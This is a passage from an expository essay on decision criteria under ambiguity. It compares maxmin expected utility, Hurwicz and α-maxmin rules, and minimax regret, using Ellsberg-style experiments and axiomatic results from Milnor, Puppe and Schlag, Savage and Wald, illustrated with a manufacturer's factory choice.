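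The objection to the rule is that it assumes the worst about an arbitrary part of the uncertainty. The agent supposes that the coin's weighting is as bad as it could be, but then uses ordinary probabilities for how a coin with that weighting lands. If caution is a reason to assume the worst about the weighting, it seems to be a reason to assume the worst about the toss too, and an agent that did both would reject every bet it could lose. Since the coin has already landed, the agent could equally say that the probability of heads is either 0 or 1, without knowing which. With both in its set of priors, it would refuse to stake a dollar on either side even to win a billion.

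The rule also offers less protection than its name suggests. A's payoff of 1 when demand stays flat could itself be a gamble, with a 1 per cent chance of 1,090 and a 99 per cent chance of −10. If the manufacturer knows these odds, A's minimum expected payoff is still 1, and maxmin expected utility still selects A over B. He would choose A for its worst case, in which he almost certainly loses 10. On this view, the fear of ruin should be represented in the utilities rather than in the rule, as with the firm that fears bankruptcy.

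Defenders of the rule can answer the last point by saying that if the gamble has a utility of 1, the manufacturer likes it exactly as much as a certain payoff of 1. If the 99 per cent chance of a loss alarms him, he has put the wrong numbers in the table. This is a good answer, but it concedes that the rule guarantees a minimum only for expected utility, not for what actually happens.

They can also deny that the agent believes nature is hostile. He need only want a guarantee that holds for every distribution he cannot rule out. He treats the weighting and the toss differently because he has evidence about one and not the other, so the line between them is no more arbitrary than the evidence. If an urn holds 20 balls that are each either black or white, that determines which proportions are possible. Likewise, the data and assumptions of Manski's planner imply bounds on how well a treatment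 works.

This defence succeeds where facts of that sort determine the boundary. It is weak for the coin, where the bounds of 0.4 and 0.6 reflect how unsure the agent feels, and 0.46 and 0.54 might have done as well. Statistical data are an intermediate case. A sample of tosses would give the agent an interval, but its width would depend on whether he chose 95 or 99 per cent confidence, which the data don't determine.

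### Pessimism as a parameter

An agent can admit a set of priors without judging acts by the worst of them. The Hurwicz criterion extends to this case directly, with β as the weight on the best prospect:

β × (highest expected utility over the set) + (1 − β) × (lowest expected utility over the set).

Economists call this *α-maxmin expected utility*, where α is usually the weight on the lowest value, which is 1 − β here. For each of the coin bets, the expected gain ranges from −6 to +16 cents, so an agent accepts either one alone if β is above 3/11. If the manufacturer puts the probability of growth between 0.1 and 0.5, A scores 1.3 + 1.2β and B scores 1.5 + 1.2β, so he prefers B to A however optimistic he is. But if he could also sell the factory for a guaranteed payoff of 2, he would sell if β were below 5/12 and otherwise keep it as it is.

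When there are only two states, increasing β towards 1/2 has the same effect as narrowing the set of priors. An agent with β = 1/4 and a probability range of 0.4 to 0.6 ranks all acts the same way as a maxmin agent with a range of 0.45 to 0.55. At β = 1/2 the range shrinks to its midpoint, and the agent maximises expected utility with a probability of 0.5. An agent who follows maxmin expected utility can therefore be as bold or as timid as he likes without a separate parameter for pessimism, by choosing which distributions to rule out.

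Halpern and Leung deal with the sharp boundary by giving each prior p a weight w(p) between 0 and 1, with at least one prior at 1. Their rule selects the act that minimises

the maximum over all p of w(p) × Σ p(s) × regret(a, s).

When every weight equals 1, the weighted rule is ordinary minimax expected regret, and with a single prior it is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. The decision maker can give doubtful distributions a small weight instead of fully including or excluding them.

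In their example, a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down a flight of stairs. If the stairs are ten feet high, one cupcake is broken, and if they are fifteen feet high, ten are. The client will tolerate one broken cupcake. The robot can carry on, go back for new cupcakes, or pay to open the box and count the broken ones.

| Act | Payoff, 1 broken | Payoff, 10 broken | Highest regret, equal weights | Highest weighted regret after the report |
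|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | about 3,900 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Count | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

With equal weights, the robot counts the broken cupcakes. Suppose a passer-by then truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This has probability 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. Halpern and Leung multiply each weight by the probability of the evidence under that prior, then rescale so that the largest weight is 1. The weight on ten broken cupcakes falls to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret from carrying on is then about 3,900, so the robot carries on.

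With an ordinary set of priors, the report would have made no difference. Each hypothesis fixes the number of broken cupcakes, and conditioning each one separately on the report doesn't change that number, so the robot would still stop to count even after hearing that the first 990 were intact. An expected-utility maximiser who started with equal probabilities would carry on after hearing about just one intact cupcake. A robot using weighted regret would need to hear about roughly 74 intact cupcakes before carrying on.

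If the evidence comes from a stable source, such as repeated tosses of one coin, the weights concentrate on the distribution that produced it, and the rule approaches expected utility. The robot then becomes less pessimistic as it learns, which avoids a common objection to worst-case rules. But this method of updating is unsuitable if the source keeps changing, as when someone tosses a different coin each time. And until evidence arrives, the starting weights need a justification, as the edges of the set did. For example, giving ten and fifteen feet equal weight depends on having listed only those two heights.

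### What people choose

If facts about the decision do not fix the degree of pessimism, a "natural" level might be the one that people show in practice. The best-known evidence comes from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. In one version, an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in unknown proportion. Ellsberg predicted that most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or white" than on "red or white". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite. Maxmin expected utility fits both, because red wins with probability 1/3 while black might have no chance, and "black or white" wins with probability 2/3 while "red or white" might have only 1/3.

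Minimax regret does not explain the pattern if the menu consists of the two bets on offer. With two acts, regret depends only on the difference between them in each state. Betting on red does better than betting on black if the ball is red, worse if it is black and equally well if it is white. The same is true of "red or white" compared with "black or white". So an agent who minimises regret and prefers red in the first choice must prefer "red or white" in the second. This holds for both ex-ante and ex-post regret.

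Experiments have mostly confirmed Ellsberg's prediction, though less strongly than the theories might suggest. According to *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022), Oechssler and Roomets surveyed 39 experiments and found that, on average, slightly more than half of subjects were averse to ambiguity, meaning they avoided bets with unknown odds. The paper also describes an experiment in which the same proportion of people made Ellsberg's choice even though the usual models of ambiguity aversion could not account for it. Some of what looks like pessimism about unknown odds may therefore have another cause.

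In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve tried to measure the strength of ambiguity aversion. They replaced the urn with decks of cards and varied the proportion of red cards, R. For each subject, they looked for r1, the proportion at which the subject was indifferent between betting on red and on black, and r2, the proportion at which the subject was indifferent between "black or white" and "red or white". They used three choices to place each value in one of eight intervals between 0 and 1/2. To allay suspicion, they counted out cards in front of the subjects and shuffled them by machine.

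| Criterion | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin over all possible proportions | 0 | 1/2 |
| Hurwicz criterion with β = 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Laplace's rule, or Hurwicz with β = 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ex-ante minimax regret between the two bets | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ex-post minimax regret between the two bets | 1/2 | 1/2 |

About a third of the observations fell in the four cells around r1 = r2 = 1/3, compared with the 6 per cent or so expected from random answers. Maximin did no better than it would have on random answers. Binmore and colleagues had expected the Hurwicz criterion to do well with a β below 1/2, but found little support for it except near 1/2, where it makes the same prediction as Laplace's rule. In their best-fitting model, people aim for an r1 and r2 of about 0.31 but sometimes make mistakes. They give the ambiguity-averse answer 90 per cent of the time when their underlying preference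 calls for it, and the opposite answer 80 per cent of the time when their preference calls for that. A version without ambiguity aversion fitted nearly as well, and was rejected at the 10 per cent significance level but not at 5 per cent.

Binmore and colleagues say that minimax regret coincides with maximin in their experiment and so fails too. That is right if subjects compare themselves with someone who could have backed any colour, because the benchmark is then the full prize in every state. If subjects compare only the two bets offered, the last two rows of the table give the predictions of minimax regret. The results then count against the ex-post version but fit the ex-ante version as well as they fit Laplace's rule. The experiment is so strong evidence against maximin but much weaker evidence about minimax regret.

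The stricter test may explain the low level of ambiguity aversion. Judged by r1 alone, between 53 and 73 per cent of observations would have counted as strongly ambiguity averse, depending on the version of the experiment, close to the 60 to 70 per cent that other researchers commonly report. But many of the same people did not show the aversion when two colours won. Trust may matter as well. A subject who suspects that the experimenter has stacked the deck believes they face an opponent, so assuming the worst is ordinary expected-utility reasoning. The figures also differed between two versions that posed logically identical questions in different words, although the first used a mainly American group at Harvard and the second a mainly British one in London.

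*Ambiguity Attitudes, Framing, and Consistency*, a follow-up by Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues, classed 28 per cent of subjects as highly inconsistent and about the same share as highly consistent. Describing the bets as losses rather than gains made very little difference. The journal version (Voorhoeve 2016) reports that consistent subjects were much more likely to be neutral about ambiguity, while ambiguity seeking was concentrated among the highly inconsistent. Ambiguity aversion was about equally common among consistent and inconsistent subjects, so it is hard to dismiss as carelessness.

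Howard Raiffa thought it was a mistake to pay more for an urn with equal numbers of black and white balls than for one with unknown numbers. If a player tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back in the unknown urn, his probability of winning is half the share of black balls plus half the share of white ones, which is 1/2 whatever the urn contains. The toss therefore turns unknown odds into known ones. Sinn endorses this argument and says that people usually admit their error when an experimenter explains it. A maxmin agent would agree before the toss. But once the coin has landed and he has to back black, say, he faces unknown odds again and would pay to switch to the other urn, so the argument holds for him only if he can commit in advance to following the toss.

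More recent evidence suggests that explaining the problem to people does not remove their ambiguity aversion. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) found that their subjects did not fully understand the problem, as Raiffa would have expected. But clarifying it moved their choices towards what models of ambiguity aversion predict, whether or not those choices also fitted expected utility. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang conclude that people find such behaviour appealing on reflection, which counts in favour of using the models to give advice as well as to describe behaviour.

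Experiments with richer choices give mixed results for the worst-case version. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, had students in a laboratory and a panel drawn from the general American population make choices at varying prices. Maxmin expected utility explained nothing in either group that expected utility did not. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each paying out in one state. The subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two.

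For each subject, Dembo and colleagues calculated how much of the budget the person would have had to waste for their choices to fit a given theory. Expected utility with equal probabilities fitted 28.6 per cent of subjects with less than a tenth wasted. The figure rose to 50 per cent when each person was matched to the better of two alternatives, α-maxmin expected utility and a looser theory on which people have a single probability distribution but need not weigh outcomes by it as expected utility requires. Of the whole sample, 42.9 per cent were closer to α-maxmin and 44.8 per cent were closer to the single-distribution theory. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was just above 1/2, whereas maxmin expected utility requires a weight of 1.

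Direct tests of minimax regret against maximin are rarer, partly because the two criteria often predict the same choice between bets that simply win or lose. In an experiment by Cettolin, which bears on regret less directly, about half of the subjects behaved as if they could not rank some uncertain prospects, and regret aversion did not explain the pattern. A test of the two criteria would need payoffs that vary more in size, as in the manufacturer's table once he has admitted a range of probabilities, and would have to establish which rejected options subjects compare their choice with.

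People also do not seem to have one level of pessimism that they apply to everything unknown. In most experiments, subjects know the prizes but not the odds. Albarrán, Alonso and colleagues (2025) hid some of the prizes instead, and their subjects favoured the ambiguous options despite being averse to ordinary risk. A value of β estimated from Ellsberg's urn would have predicted the opposite. The manufacturer may be unsure both of the odds of growth and of what growth would earn him, so he would have to decide which kind of ignorance his own resembles before taking his β from either experiment.

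## What axioms can and cannot settle

An agent who cannot take his criterion from what other people choose could start from general conditions that a good criterion should meet, which theorists call *axioms*, and look for criteria that meet them. He might require, for example, that listing the same state twice make no difference. An *axiomatisation* of a criterion is a list of axioms with a proof that this criterion, and no other, satisfies them all. Anyone who accepts the whole list is therefore committed to the criterion, so someone who rejects the criterion has to say which axiom is wrong.

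### Milnor's conditions

The classic lists come from Milnor, who compared the four classical criteria condition by condition.

| Condition | What it requires | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The agent can rank all the acts on a menu, and the ranking is transitive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Relabelling the acts or the states changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
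| Domination | An act that pays more in every state ranks higher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | If one act beats another in every table of a converging sequence, it does not rank lower in the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Row adjunction | Adding an act does not change how the others compare | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every payoff in one state changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
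| Column duplication | Listing a state twice changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | A fair coin toss between two equally good acts is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Row adjunction is Milnor's name for independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Hurwicz column assumes that β, the weight on the best payoff, is above 0, since otherwise the rule is maximin. The Hurwicz rule fails convexity because the acts (0, 8, 0) and (8, 0, 0) both score 8β, while a coin toss between them has expected payoffs of (4, 4, 0) and scores only 4β. A Hurwicz agent is therefore indifferent between the two acts but prefers either one to the coin toss.

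No criterion can satisfy all eight conditions. Only Laplace's rule satisfies ordering, symmetry, domination, row adjunction and column linearity. But under that rule, the manufacturer switches from enlarging his factory, A = (4, 1), to leaving it alone, B = (0, 3), when he lists three kinds of flat demand instead of one. Column duplication forbids this switch, so he has to give up at least one of these six conditions.

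The manufacturer needs to give up only one axiom. Laplace's rule violates only column duplication, maximin only column linearity, and minimax regret only row adjunction. Milnor's result doesn't settle which of the three he should give up.

The consistency of a list of axioms can depend on the exact wording of one of them. Milnor's domination condition covers only acts that pay more in *every* state. Suppose we strengthen it to cover acts that pay more in some states and the same in the rest. A maximin agent then cannot satisfy both domination and continuity, though few people would object to either by itself. Maximin prefers (1/n, 3) to (0, 4) for every positive n. As n grows, the first act approaches (0, 3), so by continuity the agent cannot prefer (0, 4) to (0, 3). The stronger domination condition requires that preference.

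### How the middle payoffs drop out

A few mild-looking axioms, together with some regularity assumptions, imply that only the highest and lowest payoffs of each act can matter to a choice. The axioms require that the choice not depend on labels or duplicate states, that it respect dominance, and that removing rejected acts leave the chosen ones chosen. Leonid Hurwicz first obtained the result in 1951 and published a tidier version with Kenneth Arrow in 1972.

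*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a short proof, in terms of rankings, that intermediate payoffs make no difference. With two states, symmetry makes (0, 10) and (10, 0) equally good. Splitting the first state in two turns them into (0, 0, 10) and (10, 10, 0), which must still be equally good. Rearranging the states of the second act gives (0, 10, 10), so (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) are also equally good. Any act (0, x, 10) with x between 0 and 10 is at least as good as (0, 0, 10) and no better than (0, 10, 10), so all three are equally good. The same argument works with any number of states.

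The theorem is a weaker argument for the Hurwicz criterion than *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* takes it to be. It allows the weight on the best payoff to vary with the payoffs themselves. It also allows the agent to choose by the lowest payoff and use the highest only to break ties. To get the Hurwicz criterion, the agent must also assume that changing the zero and unit of the whole utility scale makes no difference, and then find his β from a simple choice. He has to make that one judgement himself before the axioms can extend it to every other choice.

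A theorem of this kind can also count against its axioms. The blog post's author at first admired Hurwicz's approach, but came to think that considering only the best and worst cases was too restrictive and concluded that the conditions should be re-examined. Gustafsson's impossibility proof uses the same chain of indifferences. Strong domination requires (0, x, 10) to be strictly better than (0, 0, 10) whenever x is above 0, and with that requirement the chain leads to a contradiction instead of a criterion.

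Adding convexity, which says that a coin toss between two equally good acts is at least as good as either, to the other conditions makes the best payoff irrelevant too and leaves maximin, which considers only the worst payoff. The acts (0, 8, 0) and (8, 0, 0) are equally good by symmetry, so the coin toss between them, (4, 4, 0), must be at least as good as either. Since only the lowest and highest payoffs matter, any act with a lowest payoff of 0 and a highest of 4 is at least as good as one with a lowest of 0 and a highest of 8. By dominance it cannot be better, so the two are equally good. Repeating the argument halves the highest payoff to 2, then 1, and so on, and continuity extends the result to 0.

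### The conditions that separate maximin from regret

Puppe and Schlag axiomatize maximin, minimax regret and maximin joy (which measures an act by its smallest margin over the worst available payoff). All three lists of axioms include ordering, symmetry, domination, continuity, column duplication and convexity. Each list also has one condition about adding acts to the menu and one about adding a risk that the agent cannot avoid. For each row of the following table, exactly one criterion satisfies the row's conditions and the six shared ones, as long as the payoffs possible in different states overlap.

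| Criterion | An added act leaves the ranking of the others unchanged | An unavoidable risk leaves the ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Always | If the risk pays the same in every state |
| Minimax regret | If, in every state, some existing act pays at least as much as the new one | Always |
| Maximin joy | If, in every state, some existing act pays no more than the new one | Always |

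The right-hand column is von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, in its full form for the two lower rows and in a weaker form for maximin. Puppe and Schlag take the idea of an unavoidable risk from Chernoff. Suppose there is an even chance that the government will requisition the factory before the manufacturer can carry out his decision. Whatever he had decided, he would then get compensation worth 10 if demand grows and 0 if it stays flat. His expected payoffs are now (7, 0.5) from A and (5, 1.5) from B. Under maximin, he would choose A without this risk but now chooses B. Under minimax regret, he still chooses A, because the risk halves every regret without changing their order. If the compensation were worth 10 in both states, the payoffs would be (7, 5.5) and (5, 6.5), and he would choose A again under maximin.

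The proof for minimax regret depends on full independence. Chernoff mixes every act with one fixed act, chosen so that the best available payoff becomes the same in every state. With A and B, the best payoffs are 4 in the first state and 3 in the second. Mixing each act at even odds with (0, 1) turns A into (2, 1) and B into (0, 2), so the best payoff is 2 in both states. By independence, the manufacturer must rank the new acts as he ranked the old ones.

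In the new table, each payoff equals 2 minus half the original regret, so the act with the highest minimum is also the act with the smallest maximum regret. Milnor's proof for maximin then shows that he ranks the new acts by their minimum. The proof must add acts to the menu, which the weaker menu condition permits provided none has a payoff above 2. The new version of A has a minimum of 1 and that of B has a minimum of 0, so A ranks higher. For maximin joy, the corresponding step equalises the worst payoffs instead.

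The proof also shows that menu dependence comes from the mixing step. Independence applies in the same way to every menu, but the act needed to equalise the best payoffs depends on the menu. If the manufacturer can also lease out the building, with payoffs of (−5, 8), the best payoffs are 4 and 8, and to equalise them he has to mix each act at even odds with (4, 0) instead of (0, 1). The minimums of the mixed acts are then 0.5 for A, 1.5 for B and −0.5 for the lease, so B ranks highest.

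Stoye (2011) addresses the same question for statistical decisions, where each possible model of the world gives known probabilities but the models themselves have no known probabilities. He axiomatises the maximin principle, the Hurwicz criterion, minimax regret and expected utility in one framework, and finds that von Neumann–Morgenstern independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin. He also finds that maximin does not depend crucially on the weaker version of independence for constant acts. Milnor's original axioms for maximin don't include this weaker version, and Puppe and Schlag use it only to handle payoffs that differ from state to state.

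Whether independence looks like the deciding axiom depends on where the comparison starts. Maximin and minimax regret both satisfy the six shared conditions, the weaker menu condition for regret, and independence for constant acts. Starting from that list, strengthening independence leads to minimax regret, while strengthening the menu condition leads to maximin. Strengthening both brings back Milnor's contradiction. As Anderson and Zachary summarize the literature, any rule that does not imply probabilities for the states will break some axiom that one might want a rational decision to satisfy.

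All the lists of axioms so far include symmetry, which limits where they apply. A manufacturer who puts the probability of growth between 0.1 and 0.5 has good reason to prefer (0, 1) to (1, 0), so he should reject symmetry and therefore every one of these lists. The two criteria still differ without symmetry. Halpern and Leung note that with a set of priors, maxmin expected utility satisfies independence only for constant acts, while the corresponding regret rule satisfies it in full.

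### Judging the disputed axiom

The case for choosing a criterion by its axioms is that this narrows the disagreement. Two people who disagree about maximin and minimax regret may agree on all but one or two axioms, and can then concentrate on those. Statisticians have begun to apply this method to their own criteria. *New Perspectives on Statistical Decisions Under Ambiguity* (Stoye, 2012) presents the findings of axiomatic theory to statisticians and econometricians, and *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews and colleagues, 2026) axiomatises several classes of criteria for when the statistical model may be wrong.

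Li (2026), in *Axiomatizing Local Asymptotic Minimax Risk*, goes further and uses an axiom to recommend a criterion. Statisticians often judge an estimator by its worst expected loss near a given parameter value as the sample size goes to infinity. They have used two definitions of this limit. If the worst-case loss keeps fluctuating, one takes the lowest level it keeps returning to, and the other takes the highest.

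Suppose one estimator has a loss of 1 at even sample sizes and 3 at odd ones, whatever the parameter's value, and another has the reverse. The first definition scores both at 1 and the second scores both at 3. A coin toss between them has an expected loss of 2 at every sample size, so it is worse than either estimator by the first definition and better than either by the second. Li proves that, among all fixed weighted averages of the two definitions, only the second is consistent with a preference for hedging against an unknown sample size, and only the first with an aversion to it. Li finds the preference appealing and recommends the second definition.

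This work is useful because statisticians could easily overlook the difference between the two definitions, which agree for any estimator that meets the usual regularity conditions. But the recommendation depends on the case for hedging against uncertainty about the sample size, and a researcher analysing data already knows the sample size. Li addresses this by treating the researcher as someone who ranks methods before learning it, and admits that this is a convenient fiction. Someone who sees no need to hedge against uncertainty that will be resolved by the time it matters can accept every step of the proof and still keep the first definition.

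The dispute between maximin and minimax regret has the same structure. The axiom that separates them contains the disputed judgement, and people find it no easier to agree on the axiom. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) present column linearity as "bonus invariance", the idea that a bonus or penalty from nature should not change anyone's choice. Puppe and Schlag think column linearity has little intuitive appeal and replace it with independence, which they regard as standard.

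Yet the two conditions are almost the same. In the requisition example, independence requires the manufacturer to rank (7, 0.5) and (5, 1.5) the same way he ranks A and B. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so he can double all four payoffs to get (14, 1) and (10, 3), which are A and B with a bonus of 10 if demand grows. The same method works for any bonus, so an agent who accepts independence and a free choice of unit has accepted bonus invariance. If one condition seems obvious and the other doesn't, it must be because of how they are described.

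Other axioms divide people in the same way. Chernoff, who devised the crucial step in the proof for minimax regret, kept both independence and the strong menu condition, gave up column duplication, and derived Laplace's rule. Manski, in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, denies that satisfying the strong menu condition is a virtue in itself. In a second 2011 paper, *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye treats violations of the condition as the behavioural sign that an agent perceives ambiguity.

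Even the rule against choosing dominated acts has critics. *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) axiomatises maximin for problems with infinitely many states. In one of its examples, act 2 pays more than act 1 in every state, but both payoffs approach the same lower bound as the states get worse, without ever reaching it. Maximin ranks the two acts equally, so it permits an agent to choose act 1. A referee objected that this breaks a basic requirement of choice. Mosquera and colleagues replied that the requirement belongs to rational choice, whereas cautious choice is about avoiding disasters. They replaced it with the condition that if an act is acceptable, any act that dominates it must be acceptable too. An opponent of maximin would take the example as a refutation, and it is hard to see why a cautious agent should be willing to accept less in every state.

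Moving a disagreement from a criterion to an axiom is still progress if people can judge the axiom without first knowing which criterion they favour. They can judge independence this way. Under maximin, the manufacturer should plan to leave his factory as it is while he doesn't know whether the government will take it, but should enlarge it once he learns that he will keep it. His plan matters only if he keeps the factory, so he could have foreseen that he would abandon the plan. A defender of maximin can reply that the plan was worth making as insurance. While the government might still take the factory, he could expect good compensation if demand grew, so flat demand was the main danger, and leaving the factory as it is pays more when demand is flat. But the plan insures him only in the sense of raising an expected payoff. If the government takes the factory, he gets nothing when demand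 is flat, whatever he planned, and if it doesn't, he faces the original choice. This counts against maximin, and the manufacturer can understand why without having heard of regret.

The menu conditions do much worse on this test. Minimax regret and maximin joy both satisfy independence, and they differ only in which added acts can matter. Under the condition for regret, adding an act doesn't matter if it never raises the best payoff in any state. Under the condition for joy, which Gulko and Leung also use, adding an act doesn't matter if it never lowers the worst. Each condition nearly describes the benchmark its criterion uses, so someone who cannot decide whether to measure results against the best or the worst available payoff will be just as undecided between the two conditions.

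An impossibility theorem can change someone's mind without settling which axioms are true. A person may like maximin because its ranking never depends on the menu, believe that duplicate states are irrelevant, and think that a bonus paid in one state, whichever option is chosen, should not affect the choice. Milnor's result shows that these views conflict, given the conditions that all four criteria satisfy, so the person has to revise at least one of them.

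Axioms can also connect the choice of a criterion to facts about the decision. National Grid's planners have a practical reason to want row adjunction, because interested firms can add projects to the menu, but a statistician comparing a fixed set of estimators does not. An agent who must announce a plan before learning whether it will take effect has a practical reason to want independence.

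## Whether expected utility or an incomplete ranking is the neutral default

Most of the disagreements so far would disappear if the manufacturer settled on a single prior. The benchmark would cancel out, so maximising expected utility and minimising expected regret would select the same act, and the options he rejected would not affect the choice. He might therefore treat expected utility as the default and ask for a reason to depart from it. Or he might accept that he cannot rank enlarging his factory (A) against leaving it alone (B), and ask for a reason to adopt any rule that ranks them.

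### Savage's theorem

The best-known argument for having a prior comes from a theorem Savage published in 1954. He assumed that an agent's preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms, without assuming that she has probabilities. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) explains the axioms one by one. Most of the dispute is about two of the requirements.

*Completeness* means that, for any two acts, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Savage's first axiom combines this with transitivity. His second axiom, the *sure-thing principle*, says that if two acts have the same outcome as each other in some states, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what the outcomes in those states are.

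Suppose there is a third state, in which the government takes over the factory and pays the manufacturer the same amount whatever he has decided. By the sure-thing principle, this amount should not affect how he ranks A and B, but under maximin it does. If the payment is worth 5, the acts are (4, 1, 5) and (0, 3, 5), and he prefers A. If it is worth 0, both acts have a lowest payoff of 0 and he is indifferent. Minimax regret passes this test when A and B are the only acts, because neither has any regret in the third state. But when he uses it to compare acts two at a time, he can end up ranking three acts in a circle, which violates transitivity.

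The other axioms require, among other things, that the agent rank outcomes the same way in every state and that the size of a prize not affect which event she would rather bet on. Savage proved that an agent satisfies all seven axioms if and only if there is a unique probability distribution under which she ranks acts by their expected utility. She need not be aware of this distribution, only choose as if she had it.

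The theorem does not determine which probability distribution the manufacturer should have. Enlarging the factory (A) is better if the probability of growth, p, is above 1/3. A manufacturer who puts p at 0.2 leaves his factory alone, one who puts it at 0.4 enlarges it, and both satisfy every axiom. Pawitan and Lee observe that Savage explains how to update a prior with data but does not discuss how to get one.

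Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, illustrates the difficulty with someone who walks past a sign for a talk called "Arbodytes and Cyclophines". She has to give a probability that all Arbodytes are Cyclophines, but doesn't know whether the talk is about microbiology, mathematics or an ancient civilisation. Savage's axioms would permit her to say 0.54, but they would equally permit almost any other number. Laplace's rule does not help, because if ignorance justified a probability of 1/2 here, it would also justify 1/2 for the claim that no Arbodytes are Cyclophines and 1/2 for the claim that only some are, and these three probabilities add up to more than 1.

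Completeness also requires preferences among acts nobody will ever face. Gilboa considers describing each state by the outcome every available act would have in it, which avoids assumptions about causation. With four acts and three possible outcomes, this gives 81 states. Savage's axioms then apply to every way of assigning outcomes to those states, or about 4 × 10³⁸ conceivable acts. An agent with no preference between two of them has not obviously made a mistake.

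### Wald's complete class theorem

Another argument for expected utility starts from the idea that the agent should avoid dominated options, which is much weaker than assuming she can compare everything. A statistician chooses a procedure that turns data into decisions, and each procedure has an expected loss in each state. A *Bayes rule* is a procedure that minimises expected loss under some prior. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that, under weak conditions, for any procedure that is not a Bayes rule, some Bayes rule does at least as well in every state. Another common form of the result, given in Bayesian Statistics' *Abraham Wald*, is that every undominated rule is a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules.

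The manufacturer's case shows how dominance and priors are connected. Suppose he can sell the factory for a payoff of 1.5 in both states. Neither A nor B dominates the sale, but a fair coin toss between them does, because its expected payoff is 2 in both states. The sale is also not the best option under any prior, because A is worth 1 + 3p and B is worth 3 − 3p, so the better of the two is always worth at least 2. If the sale paid 2.2 instead, no mixture of A and B would dominate it, and it would be the best option when p was between about 0.27 and 0.4.

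This need not make expected utility the only sensible rule. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, points out that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if she maximised expected utility, even if her preferences do not fit that theory. Wald's own maximin rule is an example. If the manufacturer can randomise between A and B, he chooses A with probability 1/2 under maximin and 2/3 under minimax regret. When p is 1/3, A and B are both worth 2, so every mixture of them maximises expected utility, including these two. The theorem therefore permits both criteria, but if he had started with a prior of 1/3, he would have had no reason to prefer any option to another.

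### Whether the arguments point only one way

An internet forum discussion, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities*, examines how much these theorems prove. Anthony DiGiovanni asked why an agent who finds many distributions plausible should not keep them all, and prefer one act to another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution. This rule, called *maximality*, permits any act that no other act beats in this way. A commenter called Kaarel answered that results such as the complete class theorem form a "big red arrow" towards expected utility, and that no comparable argument supports a rival.

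DiGiovanni replied that the theorem describes a policy only after the fact. An agent with a set of distributions can choose an undominated policy, and an observer can then find a distribution under which it is best. The theorem does not show that she chose badly, and she could not have used it to pick a distribution beforehand. Kaarel compared this to defending a rule of praying to the Sun for guidance. Some of the worshipper's choices might match an expected-utility maximiser's, but that would not be a reason to pray.

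Kaarel is right that maximality gains no support from being compatible with the theorem. But DiGiovanni's reply refutes the claim that the theorem requires an agent to form a prior. The manufacturer can avoid dominated policies by applying maximin to his randomised options, without asking how likely growth is. Kaarel also argued, more loosely and on practical grounds, that people who assign numbers to possibilities and calculate with them will behave more coherently, for example when diagnosing an illness. This argument is persuasive where there is something to base the numbers on.

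They also disagreed about how much guidance to expect. Kaarel argued that if the set is wide enough to reflect real ignorance, maximality permits almost everything. DiGiovanni also found this disturbing, but thought that people should not adjust their beliefs to get more guidance. He has since argued in *Should you go with your best guess?* that we may be clueless about how our decisions affect the distant future. His position is a fair defence of the beliefs, but the manufacturer still needs a way to choose.

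DiGiovanni made the more specific claim that minimax regret is equivalent to maximising expected value under the distribution in the agent's set that produces the most regret. Kaarel correctly objected that different acts have their highest regret under different distributions. If p is between 0.1 and 0.5 and the manufacturer cannot randomise, he minimises his highest expected regret by choosing A. But A's regret is highest at p = 0.1, where B has the higher expected utility.

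A is the best act under the distributions in the set with p above 1/3. But without randomising, minimax regret can select an act that is not best under any distribution, as it did with a4 in the earlier table with four acts.

DiGiovanni then explained that he was assuming that the agent can randomise and that any mixture of distributions in the set is also in the set. Kaarel agreed that one could then prove a version of the claim. The chosen mixture of acts maximises expected utility under *some* distribution in the set, though not necessarily under every one that gives it the highest regret. The manufacturer now chooses A with probability 2/3, which has an expected regret of 4/3 at every p from 0.1 to 0.5. Every distribution in his set therefore gives the mixture its highest regret, but the mixture is optimal only at p = 1/3. At p = 0.1 it is worth about 1.77, while B is worth 2.7.

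The best response to p = 1/3 leaves an expected regret of 4/3, more than the best response to any other p, so an opponent who wanted to maximise regret would choose this prior. But the manufacturer can identify it only by solving the regret problem, so the prior gives him no independent reason for his choice.

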